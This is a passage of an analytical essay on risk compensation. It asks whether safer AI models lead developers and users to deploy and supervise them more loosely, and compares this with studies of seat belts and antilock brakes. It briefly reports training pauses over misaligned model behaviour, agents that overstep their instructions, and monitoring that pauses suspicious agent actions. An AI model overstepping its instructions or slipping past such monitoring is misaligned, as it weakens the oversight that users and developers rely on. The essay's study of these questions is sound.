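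The new arrangements include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. A safety case could help reveal risk compensation if it specified how widely people would use the system, because the company would have to make the argument again if it later expanded that use.

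The pauses are evidence against the view that companies always go as fast as they can. OpenAI described great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is perhaps stronger evidence of restraint, because neither an accident nor the company's own policy forced it.

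But the restraint was modest. The two training pauses of known length total about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and they did not cover all of OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Most of OpenAI's interruptions also followed failures in its own systems. A company that cared only about its own losses would still have reason to stop and repair such failures, so these interruptions are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a risk that fell mainly on others.

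A US export-control directive stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. The interruption was therefore not an example of restraint by Anthropic.

OpenAI resumed training when its safeguards improved, as the risk compensation hypothesis predicts. But we would expect a careful company that had fixed a problem to do the same. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how much risk remained when training restarted, and we can't learn that from a list of new safeguards.

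Anthropic cited its safeguards more directly as a reason to keep going. According to Axios, it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If so, a pause would have achieved little. But Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released both models, which the card describes as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company had released.

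### Whether users check less

Users decide how closely to supervise the models that developers let them use. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files or sending messages. A user can approve every action, look only at the finished work, or leave the checking to another program.

A simple calculation shows how relaxed checking could undo a gain in reliability. Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake in 1% of tasks, and its user checks every task and catches 90% of the mistakes. One mistake gets through per thousand tasks. A new model then makes mistakes in only 0.2% of tasks:

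| Model | Share of tasks the user checks | Mistakes that get through per 1,000 tasks | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 1.0 | – |
| New | 100% | 0.2 | 0% |
| New | 56% | 1.0 | 100% |
| New | 25% | 1.55 | 169% |

A user can skip much of the checking before the damage exceeds its earlier level, and may reasonably think the time saved is worth some extra mistakes. But someone who checks only a quarter of the tasks ends up with more damage than before, even though the model is five times as reliable.

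Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview warned that people can productively give more capable models more autonomy, which encourages them to supervise the models less closely, and that such models often complete tasks in ways the average user finds less intuitive. If so, users will check less often and each check will catch fewer mistakes. In the example, a user who caught only 60% of the new model's mistakes would have to check about 83% of tasks, instead of 56%, to do as well as with the old model.

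The clearest evidence about users comes from Anthropic's own staff, who gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models and got involved less often. These users were unusual because they worked at the company that built the model, and automated systems monitored much of what it did for them. Outside customers know less about a model's weaknesses, and Anthropic can monitor much less of what happens in other organisations. The company urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

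The staff's behaviour has other possible explanations. A more capable model can work for longer before it needs help, so people would interrupt it less even if they trusted it no more than the last one. Staff may also have become better at judging which tasks to hand over. Some of the checking may have moved from people to software. For its most autonomous internal work, Anthropic confined the model to a restricted environment or had another program block suspicious actions. If the software catches mistakes as well as the people it replaced, less human checking doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

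Researchers could separate some of these explanations by looking at when users begin to check less. Users gain experience gradually, so its effect should be a slow decline in checking that continues between model releases. A response to a new model should appear soon after the switch, even among people who have used agents for years. Separating trust in a model's good behaviour from trust in its capability is harder. Researchers would need two models that are equally good at the work but differ in how often they overstep their instructions, and users who know about the difference. Anthropic's remark about its staff doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trust, because it gives reliability and alignment together as the reason for using the model more broadly.

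Anthropic's risk assessments have counted people's distrust of AI models as one reason the risk is low. Anthropic noted that its staff did not trust any Claude model to do critical research work without human review, and it expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable. In its later assessment of Fable 5, Anthropic expected governments, which are generally slow to adopt new technology, to be especially cautious about AI because models did not have a reputation for being highly reliable. In both cases, a model that earned more trust would remove some of the protection.

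Developers can require some checks regardless of what users think of the model. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI expected the monitoring to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust it to reduce these interruptions. Fewer false alarms might make users take the remaining alarms more seriously, but people would also have fewer occasions to check what the model is doing.

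## Seat belts: what the studies found and how they were criticised

AI companies have not published enough figures for anyone to calculate how much riskier behaviour offsets a safety gain. Governments have counted road deaths for decades, so economists can try to estimate this offset for seat belts. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that riskier driving had offset the entire gain. Most later studies with better data found a much smaller offset, and some found none.

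### Peltzman's prediction and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made safety features compulsory in new cars, including seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel, a dual braking system and a steering column that absorbed energy in a crash (Econlib). Engineers had estimated how many lives such equipment could save. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) reviewed their estimates and argued that they might be too high, because drivers would change how they drove in response to the equipment.

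In Peltzman's theory, drivers choose how intensively to drive. Going faster and taking more chances saves time, which people can use to earn money, but makes a crash more likely. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the wearer, so it gives the driver a reason to drive more intensively. Pedestrians and cyclists then face more danger without any added protection.

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules, so Peltzman had to predict it. He estimated how the death rate had moved with economic conditions and other factors, projected it into the years after the rules came in, and compared the projection with the actual rate. Suppose the projection is 100 deaths, 80 in cars and 20 outside them, and engineers expect the rules to save 16 of the people in cars. If 100 people die anyway, the offset is 100%. If 72 of them die in cars and 28 outside, the rules have protected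 occupants, but more dangerous driving has killed 8 more people outside cars.

Peltzman was most confident of his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them unstable. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), published with a reply from Peltzman, he argued that this made them useless for prediction. The objection is serious because Peltzman compared predicted deaths with actual deaths. If the prediction is 10% too low, rules that cut deaths by 10% will seem to have saved nobody. Joksch also thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones.

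Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman grouped the victims. Peltzman counted motorcyclists with pedestrians and cyclists, so a boom in motorcycling could have raised deaths in that group even if car drivers were no more reckless. When Robertson allowed for this and dropped some measures he thought distorted the results, the model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

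Other economists then re-estimated the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in the national trend, but it was far smaller than the protection from the equipment. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

Peltzman later told Chris Strong in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his study was "a primitive piece of work", and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He added that his critics disputed the size of the response but accepted the basic theory. This fairly describes Crandall and Graham, but Robertson thought the theory had no empirical support.

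The federal rules applied to the whole country at once, so researchers in this early work had no states without the rules to use as a comparison, and better equations could not fix that weakness.

### What the state belt laws did

Mandatory seat belt laws gave researchers that comparison. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the different dates to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. They also had data on belt use in each state, mostly from observers at junctions. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11.

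Comparing belt use and deaths across states can mislead, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. A state with icy roads may have both more belt use and more deaths, however well belts work. Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time. They then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, reasoning that the date of a law depended mostly on politics. The table shows the change in deaths per mile driven that went with a 1% increase in belt use.

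| Method | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different states | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Using only changes due to the laws | −0.13% | −0.04% |

Only the first row seems to support Peltzman. Cohen and Einav thought that this sort of bias explained why some earlier researchers had agreed with him.

The last figure for deaths outside cars is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28% to +0.20%. But roughly 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them. Even at the top of that range, a 1% increase in belt use would have added about 10 deaths outside cars while saving about 46 people inside. The figure for people in cars already reflects any extra crashes, because it counts everyone who died in one.

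When Cohen and Einav looked at the laws directly, they found that primary laws were associated with a rise of about 9% in deaths outside cars if they measured proportional changes in deaths, but not if they measured absolute changes in the death rate. They called the rise a puzzle and doubted that riskier driving was the cause, but had no other explanation.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had upgraded from secondary to primary laws. They also tried a newer statistical method, because the usual one can give misleading results if a law's effect differs between states or changes over time. Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which was close to zero with the newer method. The main estimates showed no clear change in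 deaths outside cars.

Anderson and colleagues also estimated the effect of primary laws year by year. With the newer method, deaths in cars were about 4% lower in the year a law took effect, which was not statistically significant, and 8% lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually responded to the added safety by driving less carefully, we would expect the benefit to shrink.

Their appendices contain some exceptions. In the data up to 1997, the proportional version again shows more deaths outside cars after primary laws, this time by about 10%, which would cancel roughly 40% of the lives saved inside cars. This rise is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the data run to 2019. With the newer method, the proportional version instead shows a rise of about 5% after secondary laws, also significant only at the 10% level.

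Other exceptions appear in the estimates weighted by population, which give larger states more weight. Three of these four estimates show a significant rise of about 9% to 14% in deaths outside cars in states that upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. Two of those three differ only in their margins of error.

The exceptions differ on which laws caused harm. The weighted estimates show no rise after laws that were primary from the start, although those laws increased belt use the most and so should have produced the most compensation. Risk compensation is therefore a doubtful explanation, but the exceptions are still a reason not to treat the effect on pedestrians as exactly zero.

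### Britain and Italy

Britain's law raised belt use faster than any American one. From 31 January 1983, drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and most light vans had to wear belts. According to Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, about half wore belts on motorways before the law, and 25% to 30% did on minor roads in built-up areas. Afterwards, 97% wore them on motorways and about 90% in built-up areas.

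Parliament had approved the law for a three-year trial, and the government asked two statisticians, Durbin and Harvey, to assess it. They found that the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23%. Among people the law did not cover, the number rose by 3% for rear-seat passengers and 5% for cyclists and fell by 0.5% for pedestrians. None of these changes was statistically significant. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* also attributed the changes among other road users to normal fluctuation. It reported that deaths among front-seat occupants had fallen by about as much as expected, which implies an offset near zero.

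The evidence on deaths alone is less reassuring. Cohen and Einav list the statisticians' later paper, Harvey and Durbin (1986), *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, among the studies that found a significant rise in deaths outside cars. Serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths, so a count that combines them can hide a change in deaths.

John Adams of University College London, who had opposed seat belt laws before Britain's took effect, thought the British law had mainly moved risk from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists. *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982) compared countries that together had over 80% of the world's cars. Road deaths fell in most of them after the 1973 oil crisis, and they fell further in the countries without belt laws. Adams later wrote in *Seat belts* that British deaths among all road users except motorcyclists had long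 been declining, but that after the law they levelled off and rose slightly, staying at or above their 1983 level until 1991.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of belts. Countries that passed belt laws may have differed from the others in many ways, and traffic volume in Britain changed after 1983.

Other legal changes make the British figures even harder to interpret. TRL, a British transport research organisation, notes that the same Act of Parliament brought in evidential breath tests, tougher penalties for drink-driving and new licensing rules for learner motorcyclists in early 1983. If there were fewer drunk drivers, pedestrian casualties should have fallen. They barely did, so belted drivers may have become somewhat more dangerous. But fewer drunk drivers would also have meant fewer driver casualties, so belts may account for less of the fall in driver casualties than was attributed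 to them.

*The costs of avoiding accidents* (Benedettini and Nicita, 2012), a study from Italy, found clearer signs of compensation. In July 2003, Italy gave every driver 20 licence points, which they could lose by breaking traffic laws, and raised the fines for not wearing a belt. The study found that recorded belt offences then fell sharply. An earlier version of the paper gives the fall as 69%, but the correct figure is about 41%. The 69% comes from converting a logarithmic estimate of −0.52 as if it were +0.52.

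Benedettini and Nicita used belt offences as a stand-in for belt use. They found no relationship between these offences and casualties before the new system. In the two years after it began, each 1% fall in belt offences went with 0.28% fewer deaths and injuries among people in cars and 0.34% more among pedestrians. Monthly casualties averaged about 26,300 in vehicles and 1,660 among pedestrians, so a 1% fall in offences corresponded to about 74 fewer casualties a month in vehicles and 6 more among pedestrians, which offset about 8% of the gain.

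The points system may also have caused some of that harm directly. Drivers lost five points either for not wearing a belt or for exceeding the speed limit by 10 to 40 kilometres an hour. Benedettini and Nicita suggest that people who started wearing belts could lose points for speeding instead and be no worse off. Drivers could respond this way without feeling any safer.

### The crashes that never happened

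Studies that use crash tests and police reports, rather than national or state totals, usually suggest that a belt cuts the risk of death by 40% to 60%. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that neither source can show how much belts improve safety on real roads.

Police reports cover only crashes. A driver's risk of death is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash, and the reports contain information only about the second part. Suppose belts make death in a crash 45% less likely, but drivers crash 20% more often when wearing them. Their overall risk is 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66 of what it was, a fall of 34%. A study using only the reports would still find a 45% reduction, and could not detect that the extra crashes had offset 24% of the gain.

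Crash tests leave out the driver's choices, and closed-course tests remove the danger and expense that make people careful on real roads. Some researchers have tried to improve on police reports by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car. This removes differences between crashes but still leaves out trips that ended safely.

Maheshri and Winston distrust studies that film drivers with cameras in their cars, because people may drive differently when watched and reckless drivers are unlikely to volunteer. These problems could affect even what might seem the most direct test, watching the same drivers before and after they start wearing belts. Maheshri and Winston prefer totals for whole states or countries, which include drivers who never crash. But totals often can't show which groups of drivers a law affected, and researchers still need a change in the law that is unrelated to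 other influences on deaths.

Maheshri and Winston support their case by noting that studies using totals find reductions of less than 10%, far below the 40% to 60% from the other methods. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but say this cannot explain the gap. It does explain much of the gap, because the higher figures are for a person who wears a belt, while the lower ones are mostly for a law that persuades only some people to wear one.

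In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30% of people on average wore belts in states without a belt law, and a primary law added 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, the new wearers are typical drivers and nobody drives differently, deaths should fall by roughly 11%. They actually fell by 5% to 9%, which implies that roughly 20% to 55% of the expected reduction was offset. Comparing the actual fall directly with 45% would suggest an offset of 80% to 90%, which is too high because the law changed belt use for only some people.

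Even the lower range may be too high. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and they already have fewer crashes. If the new wearers had half the average risk of crashing, the expected fall would be only about 6%, which would explain most or all of the apparent offset without any change in how people drove.

The critique does not undermine the studies of state laws, and Maheshri and Winston accept their estimates. Both studies used deaths of people outside cars to test for more dangerous driving and found no clear sign of it. Peltzman's study and the British and Italian ones also used totals, so they do not leave out the safe trips. But each depends on a single nationwide change, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

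The 45% figure is also still valid, but only as an estimate of a belt's effect once a crash has happened. Maheshri and Winston see little use for such figures in policy, but we still need one for the expected fall in risk when we calculate an offset.

### What belts cannot test

A seat belt makes the driver safer without making the car faster or easier to handle, so it can help test one step of the argument about AI. If drivers took more risks after putting on belts, better performance could not be the reason, whereas it could be when a company deploys a model more widely after RLHF. The state studies suggest that drivers responded little, if at all, to a gain in safety alone.

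A seat belt doesn't let a driver do anything new with the car, so studies of belts can't show what happens when one change improves both safety and performance, as in the version of Trammell's model where the performance limit also rose. Antilock brakes, which help a driver keep control while braking hard, are a closer match for that case.

Seat belts also protect the driver, who decides how fast to go, but not pedestrians. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly protects people outside the company that develops it. The company may therefore have less reason than a belted driver to take more risks in response to the added safety, unless it expects to pay for the harm its models cause.

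Seat belts have no counterpart to the second link, that developers adopt alignment methods for their performance. Federal law required belts in nearly all new vehicles from 1968, but according to Maheshri and Winston only 19% of Americans were using them by 1985. State laws were needed to get most drivers to wear belts, which many found a nuisance, whereas developers adopted RLHF without being legally required to.

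## Antilock brakes and other driving aids that improve performance

When a driver brakes hard in a car without antilock brakes, the wheels can lock, meaning they stop turning while the car is still moving. The tyres then slide, and steering has almost no effect. An antilock braking system (ABS) prevents this. Sensors detect that a wheel is about to lock, and a computer releases the brake slightly and reapplies it many times a second. The driver only has to press the pedal hard and hold it down, and can usually feel it pulse as the system works.

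Unlike a seat belt, ABS improves the car's performance, much as RLHF makes a model more useful. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans describes driving on a narrow, slushy road with oncoming traffic on one side and a deep ditch on the other. With ordinary brakes he would slow down sharply, but with ABS he drives faster because he can brake without sliding into either. Other drivers told him that they would not have gone out without ABS. Evans compares the system to ten dollars in cash, which is worth more than a ten-dollar bookshop gift certificate because people can spend it on anything. Drivers can likewise use better brakes for safety, speed or extra trips. The extra trips correspond to wider deployment in the argument about AI.

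A German analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting antilock brakes to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. In *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Alison Smiley explained why such forecasts failed. In the early trials, test drivers braked from a speed the researchers had chosen, so the trials could not show whether people with better brakes would choose to drive faster.

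### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues tested the prediction on a fleet of Munich taxis, some with ABS and some without. They randomly assigned drivers to the two kinds of taxi. This matters because riskier drivers may be more likely to buy ABS, which could explain why German insurers had found that cars with ABS tended to have more crashes than similar cars without it.

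*Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures* hypothesized, based on the theory of risk homeostasis, that ABS would not reduce accidents. ABS does not change how much risk drivers will accept, so the theory predicts that they will drive less carefully until the safety benefit is gone.

The company's taxis had 747 accidents between 1981 and 1983. The taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ABS taxis had fewer accidents of some types and more of others. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, drivers with ABS seemed to have reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified.

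In 1985 and 1986, the researchers recorded the drivers' acceleration and braking with instruments in the cabs, and observers rode as passengers on 113 trips. Drivers with ABS braked extremely hard more often, took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers might be offsetting the safety benefit of ABS. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how much ABS helped in certain conditions. Only a driver who judged the brakes correctly would be making the kind of informed trade that Peltzman had in mind.

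The observations of driving style are the study's strongest evidence, because random assignment makes it hard to attribute the differences to the kind of person who drives a car with ABS. The accident count is weaker evidence. Even if the 747 accidents had come from two groups of cabs with equal mileage, which would have given the most precise comparison, the margin of error on the difference in accident rates would have been about 14% either way. A study of that size would miss a true 10% reduction about 70% of the time, so the result does not establish that the offset was 100%.

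Researchers also disagree about how severe the accidents were. Evans inferred that ABS had reduced total harm, because the accidents it seemed to cause were milder than the ones it prevented. Gerald Wilde, the psychologist who developed risk homeostasis theory, reported that severity did not differ between the two groups. If Evans is right, the drivers kept some of the safety gain even though they had just as many accidents.

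In Norway, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter intervals, as Gibson and Crooks had predicted in 1938 for better brakes. The researchers found no such relationship for airbags. They had expected this difference, because ABS helps a driver avoid a crash while an airbag only reduces the injuries.

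They found no difference in speed, though the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to go as fast as they wanted. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but these differences may have been due to the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars. The difference in following distance could have the same causes, since nobody had assigned the Oslo drivers to their taxis at random.

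### Which crashes fell and which rose

American researchers had far more cars to study. In 1994, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, compared claims for seven General Motors models that had no ABS in the 1991 model year and had it as standard in 1992. Buyers could not choose whether to have ABS within a model year, so the comparison largely avoids the problem of riskier drivers picking it. The institute found no change in how often owners claimed or in how much the claims cost. A Canadian insurance study from the same year found 9% fewer claims with ABS, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost was almost exactly the same.

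Evans, who worked for General Motors, used police records to study the same seven models. He compared crashes on wet roads, where ABS should help most, with crashes on dry roads. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, a ratio of 0.186. The cars without it had 1,219 and 4,865, a ratio of 0.251. The ratio was 26% lower with ABS, but among other models, whose brakes had not changed in the same way, it was also about 10% lower for 1992 cars than for 1991 cars. After allowing for that, Evans attributed to ABS an 18% reduction in the ratio in Texas, and a 10% reduction in five states together.

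In the same period, Charles Kahane did a preliminary evaluation for NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency. He studied a wider range of cars in a partly different set of states and got similar results.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS, NHTSA (1994) | Change with ABS, Evans (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | – | −10% |
| Collision with another vehicle on a wet road | −24% fatal, −14% nonfatal | – |
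| Running into the vehicle ahead on a wet road | – | −32% |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | – | +30% |
| Hitting a pedestrian | – | −22% |
| Running off the road | +28% fatal, +19% nonfatal | – |
| Rolling over | +49% | +39% |

Some of Evans's figures are imprecise. The reduction for pedestrians is not quite statistically significant, and the 95% range for rollovers is 10% to 75%. His method also measures only how one type of crash changed relative to another. If ABS had no effect on dry roads and a fifth of all crashes happen on wet ones, a 10% reduction on wet roads means about 2% fewer crashes overall. Neither the Munich study nor the insurance study could have detected such a small change.

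The gap between this 2% and the predicted 10% to 15% doesn't show how much of the benefit drivers offset by taking more risks, because the prediction was for severe crashes in Germany and Evans counted crashes of all severities in America. The prediction may also have been too high for reasons unrelated to risk-taking. For example, collisions from behind rose, but this could happen even if drivers with ABS drove exactly as before, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the car following it.

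The pattern of deaths does not fit Peltzman's account very well either, since he expected the added danger to fall on people outside the car. In 1997, Charles Farmer and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared fatal crashes before and after car makers added ABS to particular models. They found that the risk rose for people in the cars with ABS and fell for other road users. Drivers may have been giving up some of their own safety for speed, but the increase may also have been an unwanted effect of the brakes.

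The results improved as newer data came in. A 1998 analysis for NHTSA found that cars with ABS hit fixed objects head-on less often than cars without it, whereas an earlier analysis had found the opposite. By 2000, the agency's analysts reported benefits in pedestrian crashes, rollovers and crashes off the road. But ABS was still associated with more side impacts, and with more fatal rollovers of light trucks and vans, and these increases cancelled most of the benefit. Farmer repeated his study with deaths from 1996 to 1998 and no longer found a higher risk to people in cars with ABS. If drivers had been gradually learning to exploit the brakes, we would expect the results to have got worse.

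A long-term evaluation that Kahane and his colleague Jennifer Dang published for the agency in 2009 found that ABS reduced nonfatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, but had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Vehicles with ABS had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, but more fatal run-off-road crashes. That increase roughly offset the decreases in other fatal crashes, while the benefit for nonfatal crashes lasted.

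### Were drivers going faster?

Faster driving would explain the extra run-off-road crashes and rollovers. Evans thought ABS must have raised average speeds at least slightly. He had asked a few hundred people whether ABS had changed their driving. Many were confident that they sometimes drove faster because of it, and nobody was confident of ever driving slower. If some drivers speed up and none slow down, the average must rise. However, he had asked only audiences at his talks and people he knew, and the size of the increase can't be estimated from their answers.

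Evans also examined Oregon's conviction records. Owners of the seven models with ABS had 1.60 speeding convictions for every conviction for another offense, compared with 1.36 for owners of the same models without it. The first ratio is 18% higher, but Evans advised the utmost caution. Some of the drivers may have been in another car when the police stopped them, and owners of newer cars may drive differently whether or not they have ABS.

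NHTSA tested the idea on public roads. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speeds of passing cars at four sites in Ohio with a laser gun while a camera recorded their number plates. They then used the plates to identify the cars with ABS. Drivers with ABS were not significantly faster at any site, on wet roads or dry.

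They were slightly faster at all four sites, though. If ABS made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. Drivers of newer cars also drove faster in this study, and newer cars are more likely to have ABS, so the age of the cars could explain the pattern, as well as some of the Oregon result.

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes a second experiment, in which the researchers lent each driver a car fitted with recording equipment for two months, one month with ABS working and one month without. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance, acceleration, steering or lane changes. They did find the expected differences between drivers of different ages, so the method could detect at least some differences in driving style.

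Mazzae and colleagues concluded that ABS was not changing how people drove in the real world. An earlier experiment on a closed course had suggested otherwise. People who had heard about the benefits of ABS and practised with it drove and accelerated faster and braked later than a control group with ordinary brakes. But the control group had received no explanation, so the experimenters may have encouraged the faster driving by telling the ABS group how good the brakes were.

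I don't think the road experiments rule out a small effect, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Evans had warned that a change of about 1% in average speed could matter for safety but would be extremely difficult to detect in ordinary traffic. Maheshri and Winston object to such studies in general because people who know that a car is recording them may drive more carefully. A month may also be too short for many drivers to discover what ABS can do, since it operates only under hard braking. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that large increases in everyday speed explain the fatal crashes.

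### Other explanations

Some drivers may have used the brakes incorrectly. Many had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which stops ABS from working properly. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA in 1998, most drivers had heard of ABS, but many did not know what it did or whether their own car had it. Some misinterpreted the pulsing of the pedal in ways that could lead them to react dangerously. People who owned cars with ABS also tended to expect more of it than other drivers did, which suggests overconfidence as well as ignorance.

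Better information would not have helped everyone. In Britain, TRL found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with ABS, even when they understood the system. One possible reason is that younger men tend to be better able to press the brake pedal as hard as ABS requires.

Drivers may also have steered off the road. A frightened driver often brakes hard and wrenches the steering wheel. If the wheels lock, the car slides straight into whatever is ahead. ABS lets the car turn, so it may miss the obstacle but then leave the road and roll over. NHTSA staged sudden obstructions on a test track and in a simulator to see whether this happened. Some drivers did steer too much, but few left the road as a result, and ABS significantly reduced crashes on wet surfaces.

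The agency found no systematic fault in the equipment. ABS shortened stops in most manoeuvres on most surfaces, except on loose gravel, where stopping distances were 27% longer on average. A close reading of 257 reports of single-vehicle crashes was inconclusive, and nobody yet had a confirmed explanation for the run-off-road crashes.

In 2006, Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering studied airbags and ABS using data on individual drivers, which let them account for differences in who acquired each device. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both, the opposite of what the German insurers had suspected, so a simple comparison would have made the devices look more effective than they were. After adjusting for this, the economists found no significant effect on collisions or injuries and concluded that drivers were trading the added safety for quicker trips. But they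 inferred the quicker trips from the lack of a safety benefit, which would also have resulted if drivers had misused the brake pedal.

### Aids that kept their benefit

Electronic stability control uses much of the same equipment as ABS but has had very different results. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line, whether or not the driver is braking. In 2007, NHTSA issued a rule requiring the system in new vehicles and estimated that it would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. Single-vehicle crashes include the run-off-road crashes that had become more common with ABS.

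Most of the benefit of stability control seems to have survived, even though it also lets drivers take bends faster. This counts against the view that drivers will use up any improvement in a car's handling. One difference from ABS is that stability control rarely operates in normal driving, so drivers have few chances to learn how much extra speed it would allow. It also needs no particular action from the driver, so nobody can lose the benefit by pressing a pedal wrongly. Because either difference could explain the better result, comparing the two systems cannot show whether risk-taking or misuse was the bigger problem with ABS.

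Motorcycles are a better test, because riders are well aware of their brakes. A rider whose front wheel locks will probably fall, so riders without ABS often brake too gently in an emergency. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2022 that motorcycles with ABS had a 22% lower rate of fatal crashes than the same models without it. A 2015 study of three European countries found reductions in injury crashes from 24% in Italy to 34% in Sweden. Careful riders may be more likely to choose ABS, which would exaggerate the benefit. Even so, a device can improve performance in a way its user notices and still save lives. A locked wheel is so dangerous on a motorcycle that riders could offset part of the gain by taking more risks and still be much safer.

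Further refinements add little when users already have a good way of avoiding the danger. Cornering ABS, for example, adjusts the braking when a motorcycle is leaning into a bend. In the riding tests in *Motorrad Kurven-ABS*, it did not shorten braking distances compared with conventional ABS or help riders keep to the marked curve. Riders were already bringing the motorcycle more upright before they braked.

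Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car when it gets too close to the one in front. In a 2022 study, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded how people drove with it on and off. Drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit when it was on. The researchers estimated that the extra speed alone would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, not counting any crashes the system prevented by keeping a safe distance.

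That is a measured change in behaviour, which most of the ABS studies lack, but feeling safer may not be the cause. Cruise control makes it easy to set a speed above the limit and leave it there. Drivers may also turn it on mainly when the road is clear and they want to go fast. In the first case, speeding would be a side effect of convenience, much as a company might deploy a model more widely because it had become more useful.

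Newer driving aids take over more of the driving and are harder to evaluate. German Insurers Accident Research's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) draws on a database of about 500 injury accidents a year, each with at least €15,000 in damage. Drivers can switch off or ignore the systems that help them stay in lane or change lanes, and the records did not always show whether a system was on during the accident. For this reason, and because there were so few cases, the insurers did not test the results for these systems for statistical significance. Maheshri and Winston are more confident about the overall effect of driving aids, and cite their own 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths.

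Whether drivers can feel an improvement is therefore a poor guide on its own to how much of the benefit will last. Motorcyclists notice ABS as much as car drivers do, but they seem to have kept far more of the gain. The size of the original danger also matters, as does how much the device depends on correct use. Another factor is whether the driver can adjust the device. Adaptive cruise control, unlike stability control, lets drivers set the speed directly, so those who feel more confident can go faster by pressing a button.

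## Safety gear at work: workers, employers and professional racing drivers

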